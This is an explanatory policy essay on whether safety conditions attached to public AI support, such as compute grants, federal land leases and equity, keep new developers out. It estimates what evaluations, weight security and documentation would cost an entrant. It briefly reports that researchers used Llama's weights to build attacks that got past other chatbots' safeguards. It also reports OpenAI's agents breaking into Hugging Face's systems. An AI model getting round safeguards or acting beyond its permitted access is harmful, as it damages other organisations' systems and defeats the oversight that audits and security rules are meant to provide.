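# Whether safety conditions on public AI support keep new developers out and protect incumbents

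## Public support, safety conditions and the claims in dispute

Public AI support is anything of value that a government gives to a developer of AI models: computing time, vouchers, grants, loans, equity, land or faster permits. Britain, South Korea, India, China and the European Union all run such programmes. Some are meant to produce a new developer of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Governments can attach terms to their support. A safety condition is a term that requires the recipient to test, secure or document its models, and it binds only developers that take the support.

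People disagree about whether such conditions do more good than harm, and the answer depends largely on who has to meet them. An entrant is a developer that is trying to reach the frontier but does not yet have a leading model or large revenue from one. An incumbent already sells leading models and employs its own safety and security staff. Entrants can be large. South Korea's state programme now backs teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. All three are entrants by this definition, but arguments about the burdens on small firms apply much better to Upstage than to LG.

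### What support is worth to an entrant

Computing time usually matters most to a developer near the frontier. Training a large model takes many GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and few startups can afford to rent enough of them. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund gives a startup up to one million GPU hours, according to the UK government's April 2026 press release *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. That is equivalent to only about 114 chips running day and night for a year.

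Korea gives more to fewer developers. Its science ministry is raising the supply from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000 for the second half of 2026 (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, 2026). A ministry official put the cost of renting the chips for six months at about 40 billion won per team, or less than $30 million (안, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, 2026). That price suggests each team gets the full 1,000, which would be about 4.4 million GPU hours at roughly 9,000 won each. At the same hourly price, the largest British allocation would be worth $6 million to $7 million. The chips differ, so this estimate is rough, but it is consistent with the British government's plan to allocate computing worth "tens of millions of pounds" across all its startups in a year.

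The British fund also buys shares, in stakes of £1 million to £10 million, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's note *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). Companies that receive investment get visa decisions within a working day. Founders give up part of their company in exchange for the investment, and the fund took a right of first refusal on future investment in several of the startups to which it gave computing time.

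In February, EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, announced a competition that gives a single winner up to 2.5% of the machines' capacity for a year. The winner is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

Vouchers work differently because the developer has to pay the rest of the price. Some Chinese cities take 40–50% off the cost of computing, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). This discount is worth much more to a developer that can pay the remainder than to one that can't. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, warn that such subsidies may end up with incumbents. Land and faster permits, such as those in the January 2025 US order on federal sites for data centres, help a developer only if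 it or its landlord has the capital to build.

Even the generous awards may leave an entrant well short of the frontier. Money Today (2026) reported that the Korean ministry is considering a major restructuring of its programme because the gap to the leading models is still large. Nagar and Eaves (2025) estimated in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that the US national pilot for researchers supplied the equivalent of about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the whole country. An entrant will weigh any condition against the size of the award, so a modest award can carry only modest conditions.

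### What a government can ask in return

An evaluation condition requires tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a developer might have to test before release whether the model gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and report the result to the funding agency. Korea has a mild version. The second round of its programme included a benchmark from the state agency NIA that measures safety and reliability along with general performance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government: Upstage, SKT, and LG Advance* (2026). The benchmark counted for 15 points out of 100, so a team could do badly on safety and still keep its chips.

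Security conditions mostly concern the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. A developer might have to keep the weights on machines that only a few named employees can access, and log every copy.

A documentation condition requires a written record of things such as the training data, test results and known faults. An official can read it before release, or an investigator can read it after an accident.

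Many of the terms in public programmes are not safety conditions. Nagar and Eaves note that companies using the EU's supercomputers must commit to publishing their results. Such terms can even conflict with security. EUROPA must make its model openly available, after which it will have no secret weights to guard. Other terms only repeat the law. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* states that companies will undergo due diligence and must comply with all applicable laws, including copyright law. Companies already had to obey the law, so a term requiring them to do so adds almost nothing to their costs or to anyone's safety.

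### Why governments want more developers

Part of the reason is ordinary competition policy. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal but serving each extra customer costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it grows, and late starters have trouble catching up. They expect concentration to lead to higher prices, weaker products and more political influence for the winners, but they also expect intense competition among models behind the frontier. If that is right, the competition case is strong for a programme that gets an entrant to the frontier but weak for one that pays for another model behind it.

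Ministers put more emphasis on national independence. The British government wants the country to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" and to rely less on a small number of foreign firms. The European Commission talks about strategic autonomy. Canada is seeking a builder for a Canadian-owned supercomputer, a project that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) links to safeguarding national interests. Vipra and Korinek point out a practical risk of dependence, which is that a provider can withdraw access to its model and businesses that rely on it could then fail.

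Another risk is correlated failure, in which several models fail at once because they share a flaw. Vipra and Korinek describe how this could happen when many sectors adapt one underlying model, and every adapted version inherits its biases, its errors or the effects of tampering with its training data. Suppose, for illustration, that any one model has a one-in-ten chance of containing a certain dangerous flaw. The chance that three developers' models all have the flaw is one in a thousand if they are built fully independently, but one in ten if all three adapt the same base model.

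Real developers sit somewhere between those cases, and adding more companies does not by itself move them towards the better one. Vipra and Korinek cite work from 2023 in which programmers used the published weights of Meta's Llama model to devise attacks that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, even though four companies had built these systems separately. So an entrant adds useful diversity only to the extent that its data, methods and safeguards differ from everyone else's. Korea requires teams to train their models from scratch for reasons of sovereignty, and this probably also increases diversity a little.

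### Conditions and mandates

A mandate legally binds every developer in scope, whether or not it receives support. A developer can avoid it only by leaving the market or staying below any threshold that triggers it. A developer that dislikes a condition on public support, however, can decline the support and keep operating.

Korea clearly shows the difference between a condition on public support and a mandate, though the condition there did not concern safety. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, once seen as a frontrunner, because it judged that the firm had adapted overseas models instead of training its own, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. The ministry then opened an extra round in which Naver could compete again. Naver said it was not considering a new application, and NC AI, the other team to lose its place, also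 stayed out, as reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). Both lost the public chips and the official title but could still build and sell models. If training from scratch had been mandatory, Naver would have had to rebuild its model or withdraw it.

An entrant can refuse public support, which limits the harm that a condition can do. Suppose the support is worth V to the entrant and the conditions would cost it C beyond what it would have spent on safety and security anyway. It will accept only if V is larger than C. If C is larger, it will refuse and be about where it would have been without the programme.

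A developer that refuses public support because of its safety conditions falls behind rivals that accept. If an incumbent can also claim the support, the conditions may widen the gap that the programme was supposed to close. Refusing is also harder once a programme is under way. Korea's three remaining teams have planned around publicly provided chips, and the ministry has not yet settled how it will score the next stage. It has promised to consult them, but a new condition begins to feel like a mandate to a team that already depends on the support.

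The freedom to refuse public support also limits how much the conditions can improve safety. A careless developer with a rich backer can decline the support and avoid its conditions, so the conditions do not apply to the developers least willing to meet them.

Most of the public dispute has been about mandates. The best-known case was SB-1047, a California bill to regulate AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its sponsors' next bill, SB-53, proposed a public computing reserve called CalCompute. Nagar and Eaves, writing in August 2025 while SB-53 was still pending, found CalCompute far less controversial. Some of the evidence from disputes over mandates also applies to conditions on public support. A security audit costs a firm about the same whether a law or a grant agreement requires it, so figures for the cost of a task transfer fairly well. Figures for how many firms leave a market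 do not transfer, because a firm that rejects a condition on support leaves only the programme.

### Three claims

The critics' main claim is that fixed compliance costs, which do not shrink with the size of the firm, shut out small developers. A company of thirty people needs a security lead just as a company of three thousand does. Vipra and Korinek argue that large companies can more easily afford compliance because so much of its cost is fixed, and that a heavier burden can therefore entrench monopolies. They infer this from the structure of the costs, without measuring them, and are discussing regulation of the whole market. Davies and Vipra raise a milder version of this concern about public computing. They suggest safety testing as a possible condition of access, but warn that overly restrictive terms could deter valuable research. In Korea, a startup official described a different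 burden, telling the JoongAng Daily that forming and running a large consortium was itself difficult for a small firm.

A more suspicious view of incumbents is that they seek safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Vipra and Korinek list safety standards among the barriers to entry that AI companies may lobby to create. Their example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who has held up the EU's data protection law as a template for regulating AI. Citing a 2020 article by Protalinski, they report the view that Google likes that law because large firms can comply with it more easily than small ones. That view is a guess about motive, and it is harder to defend than their further claim that such proposals favour established firms whatever the intentions behind them. An incumbent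 has less to gain from conditions on public support than from safety rules, since it benefits only if the conditions deter entrants from seeking the support or steer the support to the incumbent itself.

Defenders of conditions answer that support without them adds weak links, meaning developers whose poor safety or security can by itself cause a harm that the care of the others does not prevent. Vipra and Korinek report that in 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, worried that other developers might not apply OpenAI's safety standards and wanted regulation to impose them. He was arguing for a mandate, but the argument extends easily to public support, because a government that funds a new developer without conditions may be paying to create the kind of developer he feared. Altman also runs an incumbent, so the lobbying claim is a reason to distrust him. He may still be right,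 but the argument needs better evidence than his word.

The invented figures from the discussion of correlated failure show why this claim is so hard to reconcile with the case for diversity. Going from one developer to three independent ones raises the chance that at least one model has the dangerous flaw from 10% to 27%, which increases the risk where a single failure is enough to cause harm. It also lowers the chance that every model has the flaw from 10% to one in a thousand, which reduces the risk where harm comes from all of them failing together.

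All three claims could be true of the same programme. Someone who has to judge one needs answers to these questions, in this order:

1. What does the programme require, and how much of that goes beyond what the law already demands?
2. What would the conditions cost this particular entrant on top of its own plans, and how does that compare with the value of the support?
3. When small firms faced similar rules, did they comply, shrink, sell up or leave?
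4. Who pressed for the conditions, and do the terms favour them?
5. How much danger would the entrant add if it took the support with no conditions, and which conditions would reduce that danger?
6. Could the government get most of the same protection with terms that a small developer can afford?

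## What public programmes have asked of AI developers

Six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which attached detailed safety conditions to public AI support in the form of federal land. The order directed the defence and energy departments to look for at least three sites each and lease them to companies that would build frontier AI data centres. It defined these as centres able to train a model roughly as good as, or better than, the best of its time (*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025).

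Winners would get a suitable site and priority handling of their federal permits, but they had to pay fair market value for the land. So the award's main benefit was the time it saved, which matters a lot to a company that already has the money to build and very little to one that doesn't.

Officials could also leave out most of the terms. The two departments had to include them in leases only to the extent consistent with their legal powers and with national defence, national security or the public interest.

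### The safety duties in the Biden order

Applicants had to submit a plan for securing the site, including rules on who could enter and who could access materials. The departments would weigh the proposed safety and security measures, and the applicant's ability to carry them out, as one of sixteen selection criteria. A weak plan could therefore count against an applicant without disqualifying it.

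The lease was stricter. Companies would have to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which explicitly covered any model weights developed, acquired, modified, used or stored at the site. The order did not specify the standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute were to identify suitable existing ones, with no deadline. Applications were due by the end of April 2025, so a company might have had to bid before it knew which standards it would have to meet.

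The Defense Department had a year, until January 2026, to write even tougher regulations protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them. These had to include the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services that agencies use. The Energy Department would impose essentially the same requirements on its own land. But the order's target for starting construction was 1 January 2026, so a winner could have signed a lease and started building before it saw its strictest obligations. An incumbent with a large security staff can take that risk more easily than an entrant can. The government could have avoided the problem by publishing the rules before the competition.

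Under the order, companies that owned or operated the data centres would sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute to facilitate joint research and evaluations of models for national-security and other significant risks. A separate clause required regular assessments of the models' implications for national security. Neither clause set a result that a model had to achieve or gave the Institute power to stop a release. Developers would have had to give the government access and staff time, which is a fairly light duty. The government might have learned that a model was dangerous, but it would have needed some other power to act on that finding.

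It is less clear who would have carried out these duties in practice. The order allowed one company to own a data centre, another to operate it and others to work there. Owners and operators would have signed the memorandum, which covered every model developed, run or stored on the site. An owner with tenants would therefore have had to write the duties into their contracts.

Neither the memorandum nor the security clause had a threshold for size or capability, so both would have covered a small open model that a startup adapted on spare chips rented for a week. The Institute could have ignored such models, and NIST could have picked lighter standards for them, but the startup would have depended on their discretion.

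### What the order offered to entrants

The most direct help was a requirement that the departments choose at least one proposal from a consortium of two or more small or medium-sized organisations, if a qualified one applied. The departments could judge size by market value, revenue or a similar measure, and the order set no upper limit on size. Since the two departments were looking for at least six sites between them, the requirement might have covered one award in six. Small and medium-sized organisations could also get technical help with their proposals.

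The order also addressed competition by requiring the departments to consult the Attorney General on how their choices would affect the structure of the AI market, and it encouraged the chair of the Federal Trade Commission to take part. The selection criteria included an award's effect on the emergence of a competitive AI ecosystem and whether the applicant already had a federal site or was about to get one. The second criterion looks like a way to spread the sites among applicants, although the order did not say whether already having a site should count against an applicant.

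The clause on spare computing was probably the most useful one for entrants that could never build a data centre. Operators had to draw up plans to offer startups and small firms any computing that was not dedicated to frontier training or committed elsewhere. They had to offer it on nondiscriminatory terms and make it easy for users to start and stop using it. However, the order set no minimum amount and no price. An operator that used all its chips for its own frontier training would have had nothing to offer, and a startup trying to train a frontier model would have been offered only what was left after the operator's own training and other commitments.

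### Terms that suited established firms

Several other terms, however, favoured established companies. The competition would close within 30 days of opening, and in that time an applicant had to pick a site and produce plans for financing, construction, AI training, labour standards, security and eventual decommissioning. A company that routinely builds data centres has much of this on file, but two small organisations would have to prepare most of it after agreeing to form a consortium.

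The selection criteria gave credit for experience with comparable construction projects. The criterion on permits and environmental reviews let newcomers offer other evidence that they could do the job, but the construction criterion did not. Adding that option would have been an easy way to help entrants.

The largest obstacle was money. Winners had to pay for environmental reviews, new transmission lines, decommissioning and land. They also had to procure enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour, and aim to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. These terms have nothing to do with the safety of AI models. Blaming the security and evaluation duties for keeping small developers out would therefore require showing how those developers could have paid for the power supply.

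### Revocation and the later leases

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 with a single sentence in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) gives the reason that the Biden order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". It lists no objection to the duties on model evaluations and the protection of weights, but the revocation ended those too, along with the reserved award and the spare computing for startups. The new order has no clause on any of them.

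Under the new order, a project qualifies for benefits if its sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending or the project adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Smaller projects can also qualify if they protect national security or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates them. The benefits may include loans, grants and tax incentives, so these thresholds steer help towards large projects.

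The Biden competition seems never to have taken place. It was due to open ten weeks into the Trump administration, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) described a September call for projects at Idaho National Laboratory as the first solicitation under President Trump. So nobody knows whether the safety duties would have deterred entrants.

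After Idaho, the department issued calls for sites at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. According to dates compiled by the law firm Perkins Coie, applicants had 59 to 91 days to respond, two to three times as long as under the Biden order. The longer deadlines made the later calls easier for newcomers to answer.

The calls for proposals were also financially demanding. The American Public Power Association reported that applicants would have to fund the Idaho projects entirely themselves, and the law firm Hogan Lovells interpreted the Idaho call as designed to attract "well-capitalized developers". The Oak Ridge call, the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), required developers to prove by the date of signing that they had, or would have, all the money needed to build and run the project. The project also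 had to be viable without any government contribution, apart from a possible federal loan. Such loans can cover up to 80% of eligible costs, but the loan office describes its typical project as costing $1 billion or more. A developer that gets federal land below the market rate may also face restrictions on borrowing.

Oak Ridge kept a security requirement in a different form. Every applicant had to submit a plan to deal with "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks". The department would refine the plan with the winner using existing standards and keep reviewing it throughout the lease. It could end the lease over a serious risk that the developer could not sufficiently reduce. This counts as a safety condition if the plan covers the models on the site, and the wording is broad enough to include the theft of model weights.

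But security counted for little in the competition itself. The security plan was one of seventeen elements in a factor that tied for least important out of five. The two most important factors were the return to the government and the applicant's finances. A rich applicant with a mediocre security plan could easily have beaten a poorer applicant with an excellent one, and the department would then have had to improve the plan in negotiations.

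The companies selected so far are mostly large, and the named lead companies are not AI model developers. In July, the department's nuclear security agency announced that it had chosen the engineering contractor Amentum for lease talks over a one-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). This was not a final award, and MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* noted that safety and security reviews still had to follow. Amentum's consortium includes DC BLOX, a regional company with 23 data centres running or in development across six states, so a smaller builder was able to take part without a reserved award.

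The federal government chose Brookfield, an investment firm that manages more than $1 trillion, for the Paducah site. The power company NextEra will build the gas plant and batteries. The project will cost about $100 billion, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). Brookfield expects to spend about 30% of that on construction and power and the rest on equipment such as chips and servers. The equipment alone would cost more than two thousand times what Korea's ministry pays to rent chips for one team for six months.

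A consortium led by Japan's SoftBank is working with the utility American Electric Power on an even larger project, a 10-gigawatt data centre on federal land in Ohio. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* describes it as part of a US-Japan trade and investment agreement.

These awards are weak evidence against the critics of safety conditions. The government dropped the duties on model evaluation and weights, and the sites still went to financiers, contractors and utilities. But the contests were for building and powering data centres, so their results could not have been strong evidence about AI developers either way. A new developer is more likely to arrive later as a tenant. At Paducah, Brookfield was still talking to possible users when the department announced the project.

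The terms that matter to an entrant may therefore be the ones in its rental contract, which the public may never see. The government still has some influence over them. At Oak Ridge, applicants had to describe who would use the data centre, and the developer needs the department's written approval for any sublease. The department could withhold approval until the tenant agreed to protect its weights or let the government test its models. This would work only if the lease made clear that renting computing time counts as a sublease.

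### Current programmes for entrants

Programmes that supply computing or investment reach AI developers more directly, but their known terms contain less on safety than the Biden order did.

South Korea comes closest to setting a safety condition, but its safety benchmark only affected a team's score. The ministry enforced its originality requirement much more strictly, dropping Naver Cloud even though it was a strong team. It could likewise require a minimum safety result when it settles the rules for the next stage.

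The EU's known terms cover open release and the publication of results, not safety. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and protect them against cyberattack. If the model from EUROPA, the winning consortium, is capable enough to fall under those rules, an award condition that repeated them would add little to the consortium's costs. Otherwise, only a term in the award could impose those duties.

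The known terms of Britain's Sovereign AI fund contain no safety condition either. The first companies it backed included some working on drug discovery and others on cheaper supercomputing, and a safety test designed for chatbots would suit neither group. A government that wanted a condition might check whether a drug-discovery model could help someone design a toxin, and require nothing similar of a supercomputing company. The fund already examines each company before it invests, so it could set such terms case by case.

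CalCompute, California's proposed public computing reserve, is still being planned, so there are no winners or award terms to judge yet. SB-53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, gives a consortium until January 2027 to report on how the reserve should work. The law also requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, whether or not they use CalCompute. An entrant below the law's thresholds could use the public machines without taking on these duties. The consortium will have to decide whether to ask anything of such an entrant in return for the computing.

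Signed agreements in any of these programmes may contain terms that the governments have not announced. A developer considering applying should ask for the full agreement before estimating the cost of the conditions, and outside observers should not assume that a press release lists every term.

### Proposals to ask for more

Some outside groups want governments to ask for more in return for their support. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed making strong security a condition of government help with AI data centres. The condition suits this kind of support because guards, access controls and protected hardware are easier to include in a new building than to add later. It could also help new developers. If the data centre's owner provides the physical security, its tenants share the cost, and a thirty-person startup gets protection it could not afford alone.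 The startup would still have to control its own staff and accounts, since a thief with an employee's password could get into its systems without entering the building.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, wants public support to bring public benefit. The Biden order's clause on spare computing for startups was a term of this kind. Such terms may be worth having, but they are not safety conditions, and they leave developers somewhat less willing to accept safety conditions as well. If a modest award already comes with duties to share computing, publish research and hire locally, adding a security requirement may make a new developer refuse the award. Officials who want both kinds of term need to offer more support or decide which matters more.

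They should also put the terms in a signed agreement as early as they can. Trump could revoke Biden's conditions so easily partly because no company appears to have signed a lease containing them. A developer that had signed one would have remained bound until the government released it.

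## Working out what the conditions cost an entrant

Before a developer signs an agreement that contains safety conditions, it has to work out whether it would still make a profit with the award. The calculation needs three amounts, all for the same period. N is the profit the entrant expects without public support, which is often a loss. S is the value of the award. F is the incremental cost of the conditions, beyond what the entrant would have spent on safety and security anyway. The conditions keep the entrant out only if N + S is at least zero and N + S − F is below zero.

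Suppose an entrant would lose $30 million without support (N = −$30 million) and the award is worth $50 million (S = $50 million). The entrant won't start without help, but an award with no conditions would leave it with a profit of $20 million. If the conditions cost $10 million, the entrant would still make $10 million, so it would enter. Conditions that cost $25 million would leave it with a $5 million loss, so it would stay out. The award is worth twice what those conditions cost, but it also has to cover the original $30 million loss.

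If N were −$60 million, the award would be too small with or without conditions. If N were positive, the entrant could decline the award and carry on. So conditions can shut out only developers that need the award to survive and would have little left over after receiving it.

An incumbent that already does most of what the conditions require might pay only $1 million to meet them, or 2% of a $50 million award. The entrant that pays $10 million spends 20% of the same award. It still enters, but it has $9 million less than the incumbent for chips and staff.

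Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, use a similar test in a mathematical model of a mandate. A developer submits its AI model to the regulator only if the value of releasing it, plus any reward from the regulator, exceeds the cost of meeting the required standard. That cost is the same for every developer, so those with the least to gain from a release drop out.

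### How an entrant can lose by refusing

An entrant that refuses an award can still end up worse off, because a rival may accept it. Suppose a startup expects a profit of $2 million if the programme doesn't exist. The government then offers it computing worth $7 million, about the value of the largest British allocation, with conditions that would cost the startup $10 million. If it accepted, it would expect to lose $1 million overall.

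If the startup refuses, an incumbent that can meet the conditions for $1 million takes the computing, improves its product and wins some of the startup's customers. If losing them costs the startup $3 million, it again loses $1 million overall. It would have survived if there had been no programme.

An entrant should therefore estimate N assuming a rival has won the award. The danger is smaller if incumbents can't apply, or if the government has enough computing power for everyone who qualifies.

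### What the entrant would have spent anyway

Developers have their own reasons to pay for security. RAND, a research organisation, warns that leaks of a developer's technical insights could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. An entrant with a promising model would also want to protect it, so only security spending beyond what it would have chosen anyway counts towards F.

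The law also affects what a developer would have spent without the conditions, and it requires less of small developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and New York's covers only those whose computing costs also exceed $100 million. All three define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2028.

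If a government made the same audit a condition of public support, an incumbent above the revenue threshold would pay almost nothing extra, because it would already be paying for one. An entrant below the threshold would pay the full price. Exempting small developers from an audit mandate can therefore make an audit condition more expensive for them relative to incumbents.

Other duties apply regardless of revenue. Under SB-53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, any developer of a frontier model must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. A condition of support that repeated this duty would add little to the costs of an entrant whose models are large enough for the law to cover.

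### What evaluations cost

In many current tests, an AI agent carries out a long task, such as fixing a piece of software, and the main running cost is the computing it uses. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine sets of agent tests once each, or about $4,400 per model.

However, a single run can overstate how reliable an agent is. In one set of customer-service tests, an agent's score fell from 60% on one run to 25% when it had to succeed consistently over eight. Running all nine sets eight times would cost about $36,000 per model. In the most expensive test in the article, an agent has to reproduce twenty research papers. One run costs about $9,500, and eight cost more than $75,000.

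The cost of running a test also depends heavily on the model. *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests AI agents on earth science, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5, which scored 85, and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 74. Those are list prices. A developer that tests its own model pays only for chips and power, and a public award may supply the chips. So the cost of running tests is not really a fixed compliance cost, and an entrant with a small, efficient model may pay less than an incumbent.

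Developers also test a model repeatedly while building it. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of a single run of one set of software tasks at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. Thirty-six runs would cost about $80,000, a modest sum for a company training frontier models.

Most of these tests measure general ability. Tests for dangerous abilities can be much more expensive to create. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp said that a harder test of hacking skill would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. An evaluation company can spread that cost over every developer it tests, but an entrant that had to build its own test would pay the full amount.

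Outside evaluators also charge fees, and most estimates of those fees come from people with a stake in the debate. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in comments to NTIA, a US government agency that was considering how to hold AI developers to account. The Certification Working Group replied in its comments that such costs are modest compared with the cost of development.

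AVERI, a nonprofit institute that campaigns for independent audits, estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the lowest of four levels of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000, the next $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year. It describes all of these estimates as very uncertain. According to Fortune (2026), the lowest level involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations that AI companies already arrange. A business lobby and a group that wants more audits give similar figures for a basic audit, which is reassuring, but neither figure is a price that an entrant has paid.

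A proposal in Tech Policy Press gives a much larger figure. It would have top AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a fund for independent assessments. These amounts overstate what an entrant would pay, because the payment is proportional to spending. At the same rate, an entrant with $30 million of capital spending would pay $15,000.

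Investigating an accident costs more than routine testing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models in its inquiry, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the credits free. An entrant might have to buy such credits at full price from a competitor, so a condition that requires an outside investigation after an accident should state who pays.

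Evaluators also need access to the model. Engineers have to set up this access, and the developer risks exposing its secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far an auditor could make up for limited access by asking the model more questions or using more computing power.

Researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see and use. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and computing helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for another, access to the model's internal workings was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, one layer of internal access gave most of the benefit. The models audited in the fairness and manipulation experiments were small and artificial, so the exact trade-offs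 may not hold for a frontier model. Still, requiring full access for every test probably costs an entrant more than necessary.

### What it costs to protect model weights

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sets out five levels of security for model weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop more advanced criminal groups or dishonest employees. Level 5 is for a developer that a government's hackers have made their top target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack.

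Published prices for reaching each level are hard to find. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, rate the burden of different schemes as low, medium or high. They expect mandatory standards for all high-risk developers to cost developers the most. They rate a scheme that developers join to sell to the federal government as a medium burden, partly because joining is voluntary, and they warn that very strict requirements would discourage developers from joining. Public support is also voluntary, so very strict conditions on it would likewise discourage developers from seeking it.

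Without published prices, an entrant has to estimate the cost from the staff and equipment it would need. Suppose a security specialist costs $400,000 a year, including tax and benefits. Five would cost $2 million a year, and twenty-five would cost $10 million. Restricted machines, hardware keys and monitoring might add $1 million at the start. With these invented figures, the size of the security team affects the total far more than the price of a few test runs.

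The level required matters even more. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk estimated that most frontier developers were only finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. If that is right, a condition requiring level 2 would cost most incumbents nothing extra, while an entrant might have to hire its first security staff. Requiring level 5 would be expensive for everyone.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. An essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a national effort to reach it. The Stuxnet cyberattack reportedly cost its creators about $1 billion, according to Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. A startup with a $7 million award can't be expected to hold off an attacker with that much to spend.

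Security can also slow research, because staff have to ask for access and move data through approved systems. Brundage disagrees with people who think that protecting AI from state hackers would slow research too much to be worth it, and he thinks model weights are a good thing to focus on protecting. A condition limited to the weights should burden an entrant less than one that also covers its code, ideas and every employee's laptop.

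### What documentation costs

The best-known official estimate of AI paperwork costs comes from a 2021 study that Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS led for the European Commission, which was then preparing the EU's AI Act. It estimated that compliance would cost €29,277 a year for an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost. Certification would cost €16,800 to €23,000, according to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024).

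That study is now mostly of historical interest because it estimated compliance costs for ordinary AI products, such as a program for sorting job applications, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models. Its 17% figure can't simply be applied to a $100 million training run to get $17 million, because a record of how a model was trained doesn't become a hundred times longer when the training uses a hundred times more computing.

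Wu and Liu (2023) argue in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* that the estimate was far too low even for ordinary products. They run PerceptIn, a startup that makes driverless vehicles. Before a pilot in a European city, officials asked the company to explain how it would handle 40 different risky situations. PerceptIn had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000, but the process took 400 working days and cost $200,000 because each answer led to more questions. Across the company's projects, compliance cost $344,000 on average, 2.3 times as much as research and development.

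Wu and Liu have an obvious interest in lighter rules. They also count some marketing as a compliance cost, including a $500,000 campaign in Japan partly meant to win over officials. Vehicles on public streets also need permits that language models don't. The 20-fold overrun is still believable, and an entrant should worry about it more than about the average.

A more neutral example is an audit of how the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca managed its AI projects. It took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, even though the auditors did no technical tests of individual models. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $300,000. A startup has fewer projects to review but also fewer people to answer questions. In a company of thirty, 2,000 hours would be about 12% of total working time over the 14 weeks.

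Official estimates of what developers will pay under California's SB-53 or New York's RAISE Act are scarce. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature covers the state's own costs, such as enforcing whistleblower protections and running CalCompute, so it doesn't help an entrant set a budget.

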